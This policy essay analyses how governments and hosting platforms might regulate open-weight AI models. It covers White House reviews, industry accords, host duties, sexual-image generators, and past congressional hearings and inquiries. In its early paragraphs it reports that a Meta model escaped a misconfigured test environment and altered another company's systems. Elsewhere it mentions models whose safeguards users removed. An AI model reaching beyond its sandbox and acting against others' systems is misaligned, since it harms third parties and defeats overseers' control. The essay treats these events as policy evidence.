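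MacCarthy argues that publishing the weights is a separate business decision and should not excuse a developer from reducing these risks. One test of this argument is an incident involving Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which reached the internet during a cybersecurity evaluation because the testing firm Irregular had misconfigured the environment. The model then altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed the breach on 5 August, almost four weeks after it had made the model publicly available.

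At the time, Meta planned to publish the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2. If both versions were capable enough to qualify for review, the exemption would apply only to the newer one, because Meta intended to give up control of it. MacCarthy finds this senseless, and the argument on this point is hard to rebut.

The incident is less clear evidence that the White House review would help, because the order's tests measure how well a model can hack and may not reveal whether it will attack a company without being told to. A useful review of Muse Spark 1.2 would need to examine both.

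Users can remove an open model's safeguards, so some people think that safety requirements for open models are pointless. Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, asked a Chinese open model without its safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and got an answer. MacCarthy replies that people can also defeat a closed model's safeguards through distillation or fine-tuning. This is the weakest step in the argument, because distillation creates another model and leaves the original's safeguards in place. A company that offers fine-tuning can also look for abuse and cut off a customer. A better reply is that reviewers can test the open model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

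MacCarthy accepts that a review needs consequences, and would ban models that fail. Enforcing such a ban would depend largely on hosts and cloud companies. MacCarthy would also require every model, foreign or domestic, to comply with American safety rules before entering the American market. This would give China a reason to cooperate on safety, and the exemption gives up that leverage. But a developer that gives its weights away and earns little from American customers would face less pressure.

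### The best defence of the exemption

The review exists to give the government and selected defenders an early look at new hacking abilities. An open model that trails the closed frontier by several months has few abilities that are new. By the time it appears, the NSA may already have tested a closed model with similar abilities, and banks and hospitals may have had months to prepare. It was reasonable to describe open models this way in August, when the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 had just found it far behind the best American models at hacking.

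A review would also hurt an American start-up. The start-up's own staff might have only limited use of the model for a month, and the delay, like the approval that MONITOR would require, could send customers to Chinese competitors.

The framework's secrecy strengthens this defence. A small developer would have to trust an unpublished process run by an administration that has already used its powers against one AI company. Exempting open models leaves some capable AI outside the president's informal control. Someone could therefore reasonably want Congress to require tests under public rules, with a right to go to court, and still oppose extending the current system to open models.

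The order's threshold already excludes less capable models, so the exemption affects only open models above that threshold. The argument from capability justifies exempting them only if the government has already examined a closed model with similar abilities. Even then, the open model may be more dangerous because people can remove its safeguards.

The exemption gives open developers some certainty, since they cannot see the classified threshold. But Fortune reports that companies working with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. Some fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models.

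A narrower exemption would solve much of this. Any developer could ask for a review, and an open model would be exempt only while it remained clearly less capable than a closed model the government had already tested. This test would need a fixed limit on dangerous ability, as would any test based on marginal risk.

### What the September accord covers

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The two-page document commits companies that train and deploy frontier models to four layers of control, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported:

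- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees this work.

The terms that webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes and summarises do not mention or exempt open weights. On the most natural reading, Meta and Nvidia must therefore apply the controls to any frontier model they train and deploy, including one whose weights they publish. The August exemption does not change this because it belongs to a different scheme. But someone could dispute whether publishing weights counts as deployment, a question that California's law settles with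 a definition.

The commitments would help most before an open release, while the developer can still monitor the model. The auditor assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and could find that they all do without deciding whether the weights are safe to publish.

The signers later agreed to deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each must form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have convened its board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so Meta could hire one on 31 December and publish a model the next day, before the auditor had examined anything.

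The administration announced no way to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) likewise described its terms as telling the companies to police themselves. The accord also does not bind developers that did not sign it, such as Moonshot or Reflection AI, an American start-up that works on open models.

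### Two ways to reward safer open releases

The government could reward open developers for passing a review instead of requiring them to undergo one. Hedlin proposes that it set objective criteria for performance and safety and commit in advance to paying American developers whose open-weight models meet them. It would pay only on delivery and take no shares in the companies. Hedlin thinks the programme would need tens of billions of dollars.

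The government can set demanding safety criteria, but they make the programme more expensive. Suppose a start-up must spend $1 billion to build an open model and expects to earn $500 million from hosting it. It would lose money, so it doesn't build the model. If the government offers $2 billion for meeting the criteria and the start-up has a 50% chance of doing so, its expected income rises to $1.5 billion and the project becomes worthwhile. But if stricter criteria cut that chance to 20%, its expected income falls to $900 million, and the government would have to offer more than $2.5 billion to make the project worthwhile again.

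The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October, instead proposes making protection from antitrust law conditional on open releases. The leading labs have asked Congress for this protection so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. To claim the protection, a lab would have to commit to publishing capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once they had passed independent risk evaluations.

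| | Hedlin | Manhattan Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Who would publish | American developers of open models | Labs that want antitrust protection |
| Reward | Government payment | Legal room to cooperate on security |
| When safety matters | Before payment | Before release |
| Main cost to the public | Tens of billions of dollars | Weaker antitrust rules for leading labs |

Hedlin wants more money for developers of open models, who struggle to raise it. The Manhattan Institute wants more reliable releases from companies that already have money, because people who build on open models can't plan around occasional American releases and often choose Chinese models instead.

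The Manhattan Institute's proposal has the better safety condition, because a lab would publish its model only after the model passed. Under Hedlin's proposal, a developer whose model failed would lose the payment but could still publish the weights, and might need to do so to recover some of its costs.

However, a lab that prefers to keep its weights private could benefit from failing the evaluation, because it would get antitrust protection without having to publish anything. Congress could prevent this by ending the protection if the lab did not release a suitable model within a set time. To meet that deadline, the lab could release an older or less capable model that passed more easily, as long as it was still useful.

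Hedlin also sees a diplomatic benefit in strong American open models. If the United States and China both had strong open models, they could make comparable promises about safety, and China would have less reason to suspect that American proposals were meant to damage its industry. MacCarthy would rely more on access to the American market. The two approaches could work together, since a rule that also applied to successful American open models would look less like protectionism.

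The rewards would not affect a developer that wanted neither the money nor the legal protection. Both would also require an evaluator that could examine an open model before its release. CAISI could do this under agreements like those it made in May, whether or not the White House keeps its exemption.

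## Duties on the platforms that host and distribute models

Most developers that publish their weights put them on Hugging Face, while people who adapt image models often prefer a smaller host, Civitai. These companies usually didn't train the models they list, but they control the easiest way to get them. European and American rules for frontier models put the main duties on developers, and the White House review reportedly leaves open models out, so hosts largely write their own rules. If responsibility should follow control, hosts have some responsibility too, and how much depends on which copies of a model they can control.

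### What a host can do

In April 2024 the nonprofit Partnership on AI and the software host GitHub held a workshop on reducing the risks of open models. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* describes the options the workshop produced. Before listing a model, a host could check whether its documentation covers the training data, known limitations, testing and likely misuse. After listing it, the host can act on complaints by warning the uploader, hiding the model from searches, removing it or closing the account. A host that also runs models on its own machines can see how people use them and refuse some requests.

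| What the host does | Copies it affects | Copies it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Checks documentation before listing | New uploads to that host | Uploads to other hosts |
| Limits downloads to approved users | Downloads from that page | Copies that approved users pass on |
| Labels a model as risky or altered | Copies people find through that page | Copies people get elsewhere |
| Removes a model | Future downloads from that page | Copies people already have, and new uploads under another name |
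| Refuses to run a model | Use on the host's machines | Use on anyone else's machines |

These powers matter most for very large models, because most users would lose access if the main hosts and cloud companies refused to run them. An image model that fits on a home computer is much harder to control this way. Hosts also have more power over uploaders, who need an account, than over people who only download.

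Reviewing every model by hand before listing it would be impractical. At half an hour each, reviewing the two million public models that Hugging Face had by 2025 would take about 550 people a full year. Partnership on AI adds that developers constantly revise their models, and that approving models might make a host start to look like a publisher instead of a neutral platform.

Software could check most uploads and leave the riskiest for people to review. Hugging Face already uses a scanner called Guardian, which has helped find security flaws in thousands of models, according to Özcan and colleagues. But Guardian looks for technical problems such as backdoors and malicious code, and doesn't test whether a model can help someone make a biological virus. The host would have to rely on the developer's tests for that or run its own, but it could at least refuse to list a very large model submitted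 without test results.

Models altered to remove their safeguards are another difficulty. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face carries thousands of "uncensored" versions of advanced open models, including hundreds made from OpenAI's gpt-oss. Removing these versions would hinder people who don't know how to strip out safeguards themselves, but anyone with the skill could make a new one from the original. A host should therefore think hard before listing any model that would be too dangerous to list without its safeguards.

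### Licences that restrict use

Some developers publish weights under a licence that forbids uses such as harassment or fraud. Breaches are hard to detect because people use the models privately and the output rarely shows which model produced it.

Punishing a breach is even harder. Partnership on AI notes that usually only the rights holder, or someone acting for it, can enforce the licence. A woman whose face appears in a fake sexual image therefore can't normally rely on the licence of the model that made it. The developer could sue, but it would have to pay for a case about somebody else's injury, perhaps against an anonymous person abroad. Partnership on AI suggests that enforcement may need its own funding. It also warns that restrictions could push users towards models with fewer conditions, which might reduce investment in the safest models.

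Licences probably influence companies that have lawyers and a reputation to protect, and they can give a host a reason to act. Partnership on AI proposes that hosts list the licences whose terms are clear enough to enforce when someone asks for a model's removal. This could work against a fine-tuned model with a public page, but it would do nothing about private use.

### Staged release and verified users

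In a staged release, a developer first gives access to a few people, then to more as evidence of safety accumulates. The Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels think tank where Özcan and colleagues work, wants to combine this with tiers, so that developers release a model more openly the safer they have shown it to be. Most models would stay open to everyone. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it.

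Özcan and colleagues cite the example of biomedical databases such as the UK Biobank, which let approved researchers use sensitive data under security rules. Other people could experiment with the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that does not give them the weights. Petropoulos and colleagues would also limit some weights to approved uses in high-stakes fields, though they accept that adapting the database approach to AI would need careful design. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these tiers of access.

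The main weakness of verified access is that one leak can defeat it. Meta originally offered LLaMA's weights to approved researchers, but the weights soon leaked. Suppose each approved user has a 0.1% chance of leaking a model in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is then about 5% with 50 users and about 63% with 1,000. Verified access therefore works best for small groups, or for giving defenders a few months to prepare before a wider release.

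A sandbox lets people use a model without getting its weights, but they lose the privacy and permanence of a downloaded copy. Both systems cost money to run, and small laboratories might find it harder than famous universities to get approval. These are acceptable drawbacks for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, but not for an ordinary model.

### Sexual image generators

Sexual images made without the subject's consent are the best-documented harm from open models, and most rules on them came after the harm had begun. Some of the problem started with training data. In 2023, Stanford researchers examined LAION-5B, a public dataset of links to more than five billion captioned images. They compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known child abuse material, and outside child-protection organisations confirmed more than 1,000 matches. Early versions of Stable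 Diffusion, a popular family of open image models, were trained on parts of this dataset.

Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, argue that abuse images in training data enable models to produce more of them. But confirmed matches made up only about one in five million of the images, and a model may also combine what it learns from innocent pictures of children and from adult pornography. Partnership on AI therefore advises developers to keep pictures of children separate from adult pornography in training data, as well as to remove known abuse images.

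Most of the later problem came from people who adapted finished models. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, which users had downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. They also sorted by hand 15,349 adapted versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer open image model. Just over 2,000 imitated real people, 96% of whom were women. Some of those imitated were barely public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

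About 80% of the Celebrity models used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that needs little computing power. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. For a layer with a grid of 3,000 by 3,000 weights, or 9 million in total, LoRA can train two strips of 3,000 by 16, which contain only 96,000 numbers and multiply together to produce an adjustment for the whole grid. According to the guides and model descriptions that Hawkins and colleagues reviewed, someone could adapt a model to a particular person in about 15 minutes on a good home computer, with as few as 20 photographs.

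The count of 34,439 covers models that imitate real people, whether or not they are known to make sexual images. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of them "sexy" and well under 1% "nude" or "nsfw". But Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to hide what their models were for. The researchers didn't generate any images, for ethical reasons, and download counts don't show how many images people made. The study also missed models that people shared privately.

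The newest figures on child abuse images come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The monthly rate was about 2.8 times as high as in 2025. The 40% rise usually given in headlines compares a six-month total with a twelve-month total.

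InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026), citing The Guardian, explains that the count covers still images that IWF assessed as meeting the legal definition of child sexual abuse material. It leaves out videos, of which IWF found 3,443 in 2025. The count also depends on what analysts find and recognise, so better searching could raise it. Analysts used to be able to spot AI images often by their overly polished look, but IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that this stopped working in 2025. Some AI images may therefore be counted as photographs.

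A separate service for children, run with the helpline Childline, received 420 reports of suspected fake sexual images in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* cautions that other editing tools may have produced some of the images. None of these IWF counts distinguishes images made with open models from those made with closed ones.

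### Removals and new laws

Hosts acted first, though unevenly. At the time of Hawkins and colleagues' study, Hugging Face already banned content that depicted people without their explicit consent, but it still hosted almost 200 models of real people. Civitai's rules mainly covered the example pictures on a model's page, so an uploader could offer a model that could make sexual images of an actress as long as the example pictures followed the rules. Civitai was stricter about children. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse images, and the researchers found no models on the site designed to produce photorealistic images of children.

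In April 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people. The news site 404 Media then found that users had copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, as Ding and colleagues recount. That is only about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted, so although people often cite the copying as a reason for pessimism about removal, the ban may have made many of the models harder to find, even if others moved to private groups.

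The US Take It Down Act, which followed in May 2025, prohibits publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, it has also required online platforms to remove a reported image within 48 hours, a duty the Federal Trade Commission enforces. This duty applies only to images, so the model that made a removed image can remain available and be used to make more.

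State laws rarely fill this gap. Ding and colleagues read 63 of them, from 44 states, and found only five that explicitly addressed technology companies. Tennessee targets tools designed to make such images, which could include a model adapted for that purpose. Arkansas lets its attorney general sue a provider if people used its technology to make such images and the technology lacked reasonable safeguards. This rule could reach the developer of a general-purpose open model, but it doesn't settle whether a safeguard is reasonable when users can easily remove it.

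Britain went further in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April. The Act makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a "CSA image-generator", meaning something made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years. The definition includes computer programs and electronic information, so it should cover model weights. A host doesn't commit the offence by storing a user's file if it didn't know what the file was and removes it promptly on finding out. Hosts therefore have a good reason to respond to reports, but no duty to check models before listing them.

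The offence is aimed at people who adapt models for abuse. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* states that the offence will not criminalise AI developers. It describes offenders who train ordinary models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child and then sell the results. The IWF found one web page linking to models that imitated 128 named victims.

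The Act also addresses a legal obstacle to testing. Making or possessing child abuse images is a crime, so a developer that checked whether its model could produce them risked prosecution. The government argued in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* that this left no way to act until someone had created and shared the images. Under the Act, ministers can make regulations that give a defence to testers they have authorised, covering abuse images, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies*). A minister told the House of Lords that testers would have to meet rigorous conditions, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

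| British measure | Who it affects | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Offence of creating or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult | The person who makes or requests it | In force since 6 February 2026 |
| Removal of reported intimate images within 48 hours | Online platforms and search engines | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| Offence of making or supplying a child abuse image generator | People who adapt, hold or share such models | Passed, but not yet in force in August 2026 |
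| Defence for authorised testing | Developers and others whom ministers approve | Passed, but requires regulations |

The first measure comes from an earlier law, which the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought into force. The 2026 Act lets ministers decide when the offence on image generators takes effect. In October, InternetUA described such models as already banned. Ministers may have brought the offence into force by then, or InternetUA may have treated a law that had passed as one in force.

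The testing defence allows developers to test models but does not require them to. The IWF wants companies to evaluate and safeguard models before release, according to ESCB's *Hundreds of British under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*. Parliament could hardly have imposed that duty for child abuse images while the tests were illegal.

### What a duty before release could have prevented

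Developers could have removed the abuse images in LAION-5B before releasing any model. Matching files against databases of known images doesn't require predicting how people will misuse a model, and a law could have made it compulsory. Victims' images would then not have been used in training. It is less certain how much this would have reduced the large number of AI-generated abuse images that followed, because offenders can add such material to the training data themselves. Ding and colleagues cite research in which models could still produce abuse images after developers had filtered the training data.

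People made the celebrity models by adapting models that had already been released, and no developer could have removed every face that someone might add with 20 photographs. But the developer of Flux could have foreseen the problem. By the time Flux was released in August 2024, Civitai had hosted Celebrity models for almost two years, and in February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues had identified fake sexual images as a case where open models added considerable risk. Uploads of Celebrity models jumped in the month Flux came out. By December, 44% of the new Flux adaptations in the study's Civitai sample imitated real people.

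A duty to assess likely adaptations would have alerted the developer to this evidence. The developer might then have removed sexual images from the training data, which would have made misuse harder without affecting most artists. Withholding Flux altogether would have been much harder to justify, since people also use image models in advertising, animation and education, and Stable Diffusion was already available.

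Civitai was better placed to prevent this harm than the developers of the original models. Its uploaders had labelled more than 34,000 models as imitations of celebrities, often with the person's name in the title. The site could have required proof of consent before listing them, as Hawkins and colleagues propose, and software could have found most of them. Acting against frequent uploaders would also have helped, since one user had posted 975. A duty on hosts to check models before listing them can therefore prevent harms that a duty on the original developers would not prevent.

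Neither duty would do much about a criminal who trains a model on abuse images and shares it privately. Criminal law should deal with that. The websites and apps that "undress" people in photographs are harder to assess because they rarely disclose which model they use. Some may use open models and others closed ones, so nobody knows how much of this harm a rule on open releases would have prevented.

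Closed models can cause the same harm. In late December 2025, users of X got xAI's chatbot Grok to produce thousands of sexualised images of women and children. A test before launch could have revealed the problem, and xAI could change the service afterwards, but this control helps only if the company uses it everywhere the model is available. When X limited the chatbot's image feature to paying users in January, journalists found that non-paying users could still use it through Grok's website and app.

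### Enforcing a ban on published weights

Tony Peng, a reporter who covers AI, argues that banning a model the government considers too dangerous would be useless once its weights are public, because people share weights around the world within minutes. Legitimate American companies and researchers would obey the ban, while criminals abroad would download the model anyway.

MacCarthy quotes Peng and compares this with the argument that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding. Governments ban child abuse images and copyright infringement even though some people ignore those laws. Most users would get a banned model from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. A ban would push the model underground, where ordinary companies and users would find it much less attractive.

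Peng is right that a ban can't recover the copies. Whether a download takes minutes depends on the model and the connection. A model with 3 trillion weights, stored at half a byte each, is a 1.5-terabyte download. That takes more than three hours on a fast home connection of one gigabit a second, and about two minutes in a data centre with a connection 100 times faster. A few copies outside American jurisdiction would be enough to keep the model available permanently.

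But someone with a copy of a model still needs hardware that can run it. A ban on running the largest language models could stop many casual misusers, who would have to rent that hardware. It would do far less to stop misuse of a small adapted image model. Peng's argument is therefore strongest for the models behind most fake sexual images, while MacCarthy's is stronger for the largest language models. Even with the largest models, a foreign government or a well-funded criminal group could run a copy on its own machines.

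Experience with sexual images suggests that pressure on companies can work when a service depends on them. MrDeepFakes, a website with more than 650,000 users, closed in May 2025 after an essential service provider cut it off and it lost data. But a model on someone's hard drive doesn't need continuous hosting the way a website does. A ban on one host also only moves people to the next unless that host enforces it too, as with the 5,000 models that moved from Civitai to Hugging Face.

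Enforcement would be easier if regulators gave hosts digital fingerprints of the banned files. Hosts could use these to find exact copies, but fine-tuning the model slightly or saving it in another format would change the fingerprint. Hosts would then have to judge whether an upload was derived from the banned model, and the law could protect hosts that make honest mistakes, as the British offence does.

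Harm to legitimate users also matters. Hugging Face used an open Chinese model to investigate the July attack on its systems when hosted models refused to help. A ban on that model would have denied it to the investigators, while attackers who already had copies could have kept using them. This is a strong argument against banning a model when its abilities help defenders and are widely available elsewhere. The argument is much weaker for a model that gives unusual help with biological weapons, because few people have a legitimate need for that help and even a partial reduction in access could save many lives.

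MacCarthy sees foreign jurisdictions as the main obstacle and proposes cooperation with China, noting that the two countries already work together against child abuse networks and online scams. A shared ban would cover many more hosts and cloud companies. But Beijing would have to accept the evidence against Chinese developers and act on it, which is more likely if a model poses a pandemic risk than if it is only good at hacking.

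## How hearings, letters and inquiries have shaped the rules

Before lawmakers can set duties for AI developers, they have to find out what developers already do. In the United States, congressional committees do much of this work. A committee can invite executives to testify, send them written questions and publish the answers. It can also issue a subpoena, a legal order to appear or hand over documents. Sworn testimony is more credible than a press release because lying to Congress is a crime.

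A committee can't order a developer to test a model, hold back its weights or pay a fine. Only a statute, or an agency acting under one, can do that. A company can ignore a letter from two senators, which has less force than a subpoena, but companies often respond anyway because they care about their reputations and fear a harsher law later. The effect of oversight is hard to measure, since a company that changes course after a hearing may have already planned to do so.

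### The LLaMA letter

On 16 May 2023 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on rules for AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman testified that government intervention "will be critical to mitigate the risks of increasingly powerful" systems (O'Brien, 2023). The three witnesses, from OpenAI, IBM and New York University, favoured licensing and transparency requirements, and members called for a new federal agency, according to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump (2023). Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023) only as the sender of a letter.

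Three weeks later the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, turned to open models. Meta had offered LLaMA's weights to approved researchers in February, and within days someone had posted the full model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, which Senator Hawley's office's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023) reproduces, the senators wrote that Meta appeared to have "failed to conduct any meaningful risk assessment in advance of release". They gave the company nine days to answer nine questions, including:

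- how it had assessed the chance that the weights would spread beyond approved researchers, and what would follow if they did
- how many researchers it had approved, and how it had vetted them
- whether it had considered a hosted service or a sandbox instead
- whether it had rules for when a model should not be public
- whether it would publish documentation like OpenAI's for GPT-4

These questions imply that developers should assess the risk before release, consider safer ways to give access, decide by a stated standard and publish their reasoning. The senators accepted that outsiders can find flaws in open models and that keeping AI in a few companies' hands could stifle competition, and they did not ask for a ban.

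Their evidence of harm was weaker than their questions. They noted that LLaMA would write a message from someone pretending to be a son in trouble who needed money, which ChatGPT refused to write. But their example of serious abuse, sexual images of real people, involved Stable Diffusion. The known uses of LLaMA they listed included automated conversations on Tinder and a Stanford chatbot that its makers soon withdrew because it gave wrong and troubling answers.

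### The charge of intimidation

Critics told the technology news site VentureBeat that the letter threatened open-source AI in general. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called it the "politics of intimidation". The senators hadn't said they would regulate Meta, but Thierer saw an implied "or else". He expected lawmakers to put similar pressure on the platforms that host open models. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, said, without giving evidence, that it "almost feels like OpenAI and Congress are working together now".

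Christopher Manning, director of Stanford's AI laboratory, raised the more substantial objection that Meta's release had made little difference. LLaMA was much smaller than the best closed models, and a research institute in the United Arab Emirates had since published a better model than LLaMA. Manning was making an argument about marginal risk eight months before Kapoor and colleagues set out their six steps. He still wanted government and researchers to develop rules for everyone who builds or uses large models.

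Thierer's charge deserves to be taken seriously, because officials who get their way through letters avoid both a vote and court review. But Meta didn't act intimidated. Zuckerberg declined to comment and told staff that Meta remained committed to open science. A week after the letter, VentureBeat described reports that Meta was preparing a version of LLaMA for commercial use, and in July Meta made Llama 2 free to the public. A start-up without Meta's lawyers might have been more cautious.

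The letter may have led Meta to publish more about its safety work. At a hearing on 25 July, Blumenthal said that Llama 2 had come with more documentation of that work, which was among the things the senators had asked for. But Meta had other possible reasons to provide it. The company was now offering a commercial product, and business customers would have wanted such documentation too. It also joined the White House's voluntary safety commitments that month. The letter plainly didn't slow the release, as Meta went from approving researchers one by one to letting almost anyone download the weights.

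### What witnesses said about open release

All three witnesses at the July hearing worried about where open release was heading. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that the open models released so far carried fairly limited risks and that smaller ones might do more good than harm (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-108*). But he thought that continuing to scale them up was "going down a very dangerous path", and he expected frontier models to pose serious biological risks within two or three years. He wanted to challenge advocates of open release to find safeguards that users could not easily remove.

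Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer and longtime supporter of open-source software, wanted the government to define which systems are dangerous, keep the definition up to date, and make sure developers evaluate such systems carefully before releasing them. *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, from Senator Blumenthal's office, quotes him explaining that a model that cost $100 million to train can be adapted very cheaply to a task such as trolling. Bengio also suggested that universities set up ethics boards for AI, as they have for medicine, because a rich criminal could use their published code to train a dangerous model.

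Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, preferred penalties. The government would force a company to withdraw any system that broke certain rules until the company could show that the violation would never happen again. Amodei agreed that regulators needed a way to recall models in case tests were wrong. A recall can work for a hosted service, but not for weights that people have already downloaded. For open models, Russell suggested liability instead. He compared their developers to a company that sold enriched uranium in supermarkets with a warning label, which would not excuse the company if a customer made a bomb.

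Nobody on the panel argued for publishing the most capable models, so the senators did not hear the best arguments from the other side. The House Science Committee had heard from that side in June, when Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told it that open-source AI was "extremely aligned" with American interests, as VentureBeat reported.

In September, senators invited Zuckerberg and other technology leaders to a forum. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Tristan Harris of the nonprofit Center for Humane Technology said there that his organisation had got Llama 2 to describe how to make dangerous biological compounds. Zuckerberg reportedly answered that people could find such information online. They disagreed about how much Llama 2 added to what was already available, which a forum can't settle without a test. Zuckerberg told reporters that open source "helps level the playing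 field", Fortune (2023) reported.

Six days after the forum, Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, testified before the Senate Intelligence Committee. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), he argued that sharing models lets many people find and fix weaknesses, and that publishing current tools could let the United States improve its models faster than rivals could build on those tools. The committee's chair, Mark Warner, was less confident, warning in the committee's *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that published weights help foreign governments as much as they help start-ups and hobbyists. He expected those governments to use the weights for military and intelligence work.

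Three years later the strongest open models are Chinese, contrary to what LeCun's argument would have led the senators to expect. That doesn't prove Warner right either, since Chinese companies might have caught up without American weights. Most usefully, LeCun conceded in his testimony that not every model can or should be open, and he welcomed work with regulators on transparency, standards for simulated attacks and safety measures. Anyone who later proposed testing before release could cite Meta's own chief scientist. Meta answered further written questions in January 2024.

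### The NTIA's advice

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report their safety tests to the government. It also told the Commerce Department to consult the public about powerful models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) received 332 comments and held two public events. The order clearly led to this inquiry, but it is less clear that the senators' letter led to the order, because the order covered many subjects and came after several other companies had published strong models.

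In July 2024 the agency reported that the evidence on marginal risk was too weak to justify restricting weights, but also too weak to rule out restrictions later. A ban would itself make evidence harder to collect, because researchers would lose access to the models. NTIA's *Recommendations* therefore proposes that the government monitor open models in three steps:

1. It collects evidence about capabilities, risks and benefits, and chooses warning signs for each risk.
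2. It compares those signs with thresholds it has set in advance.
3. If a risk crosses its threshold and substantially outweighs the benefits, the government acts. It could require a licence before release, allow only hosted access or make platforms remove the weights. It could also act elsewhere, for example by restricting physical materials.

The agency also wanted the government to define which models should be tested before anyone publishes their weights, and to make the results public where possible. It would require audits of some closed models too, because what they can do today is a good guide to what open models will do soon. People often summarise this advice as "monitor, don't restrict", which leaves out these important measures.

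The agency calls the time between these two events the "policymaking runway". Officials need enough time to notice a new ability in a closed model, decide what to do and act before an open model has the same ability. UK AISI estimates that this gap is four to seven months for hacking, so a government that began drafting rules only after a closed model showed the ability would almost certainly be too late. That is a good reason to choose the thresholds and responses in advance, as the agency recommended.

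The agency also explained why size is a poor threshold. Biden's order defined powerful models partly as those with at least tens of billions of weights. Meta's later Llama 3 8B has only 8 billion, but it beat Llama 2 70B, which has 70 billion, on several benchmarks. Some AI tools for designing proteins and DNA have only hundreds of millions. These examples also weaken Manning's use of LLaMA's size as a sign that it was safe to publish.

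NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) acknowledges the main objection to the agency's own approach, which is that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might arise only after someone has developed or released a model with the dangerous ability. If the evidence comes from an open model, the restriction comes too late. NTIA proposed better monitoring, but it also said that the government lacked the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks.

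Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the administration's AI plan that July encouraged open-weight models. Some of the monitoring continues at CAISI, the successor to the institute that the agency expected to do the testing. CAISI now measures how far open models trail closed ones, but the government has not published a set of thresholds with a planned response to each. Its June 2026 order created a classified threshold for hacking ability, though the resulting review reportedly exempts open models. The agency saw tests of closed models as an early warning about open ones, which gives that exemption some support, but it also recommended testing open models.

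### California's SB 1047

California's legislature tried to write binding rules while the NTIA was still collecting comments. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form, the bill covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order, and cost more than $100 million. Before releasing such a model, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would have barred release if an unreasonable risk remained.

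The bill neither banned open release nor exempted it. Open developers worried most about being responsible for other people's versions of their models. The original developer would have remained responsible for a fine-tuned model unless the fine-tuner used at least 3×10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. That much computation costs about $42 million at the chip prices in the FRONTIER Act example, and removing a model's safeguards costs a tiny fraction of that. A developer would therefore have had to show that its model was acceptably safe even with its safeguards removed. This was a demanding standard, but a year later OpenAI chose to study the same question for gpt-oss.

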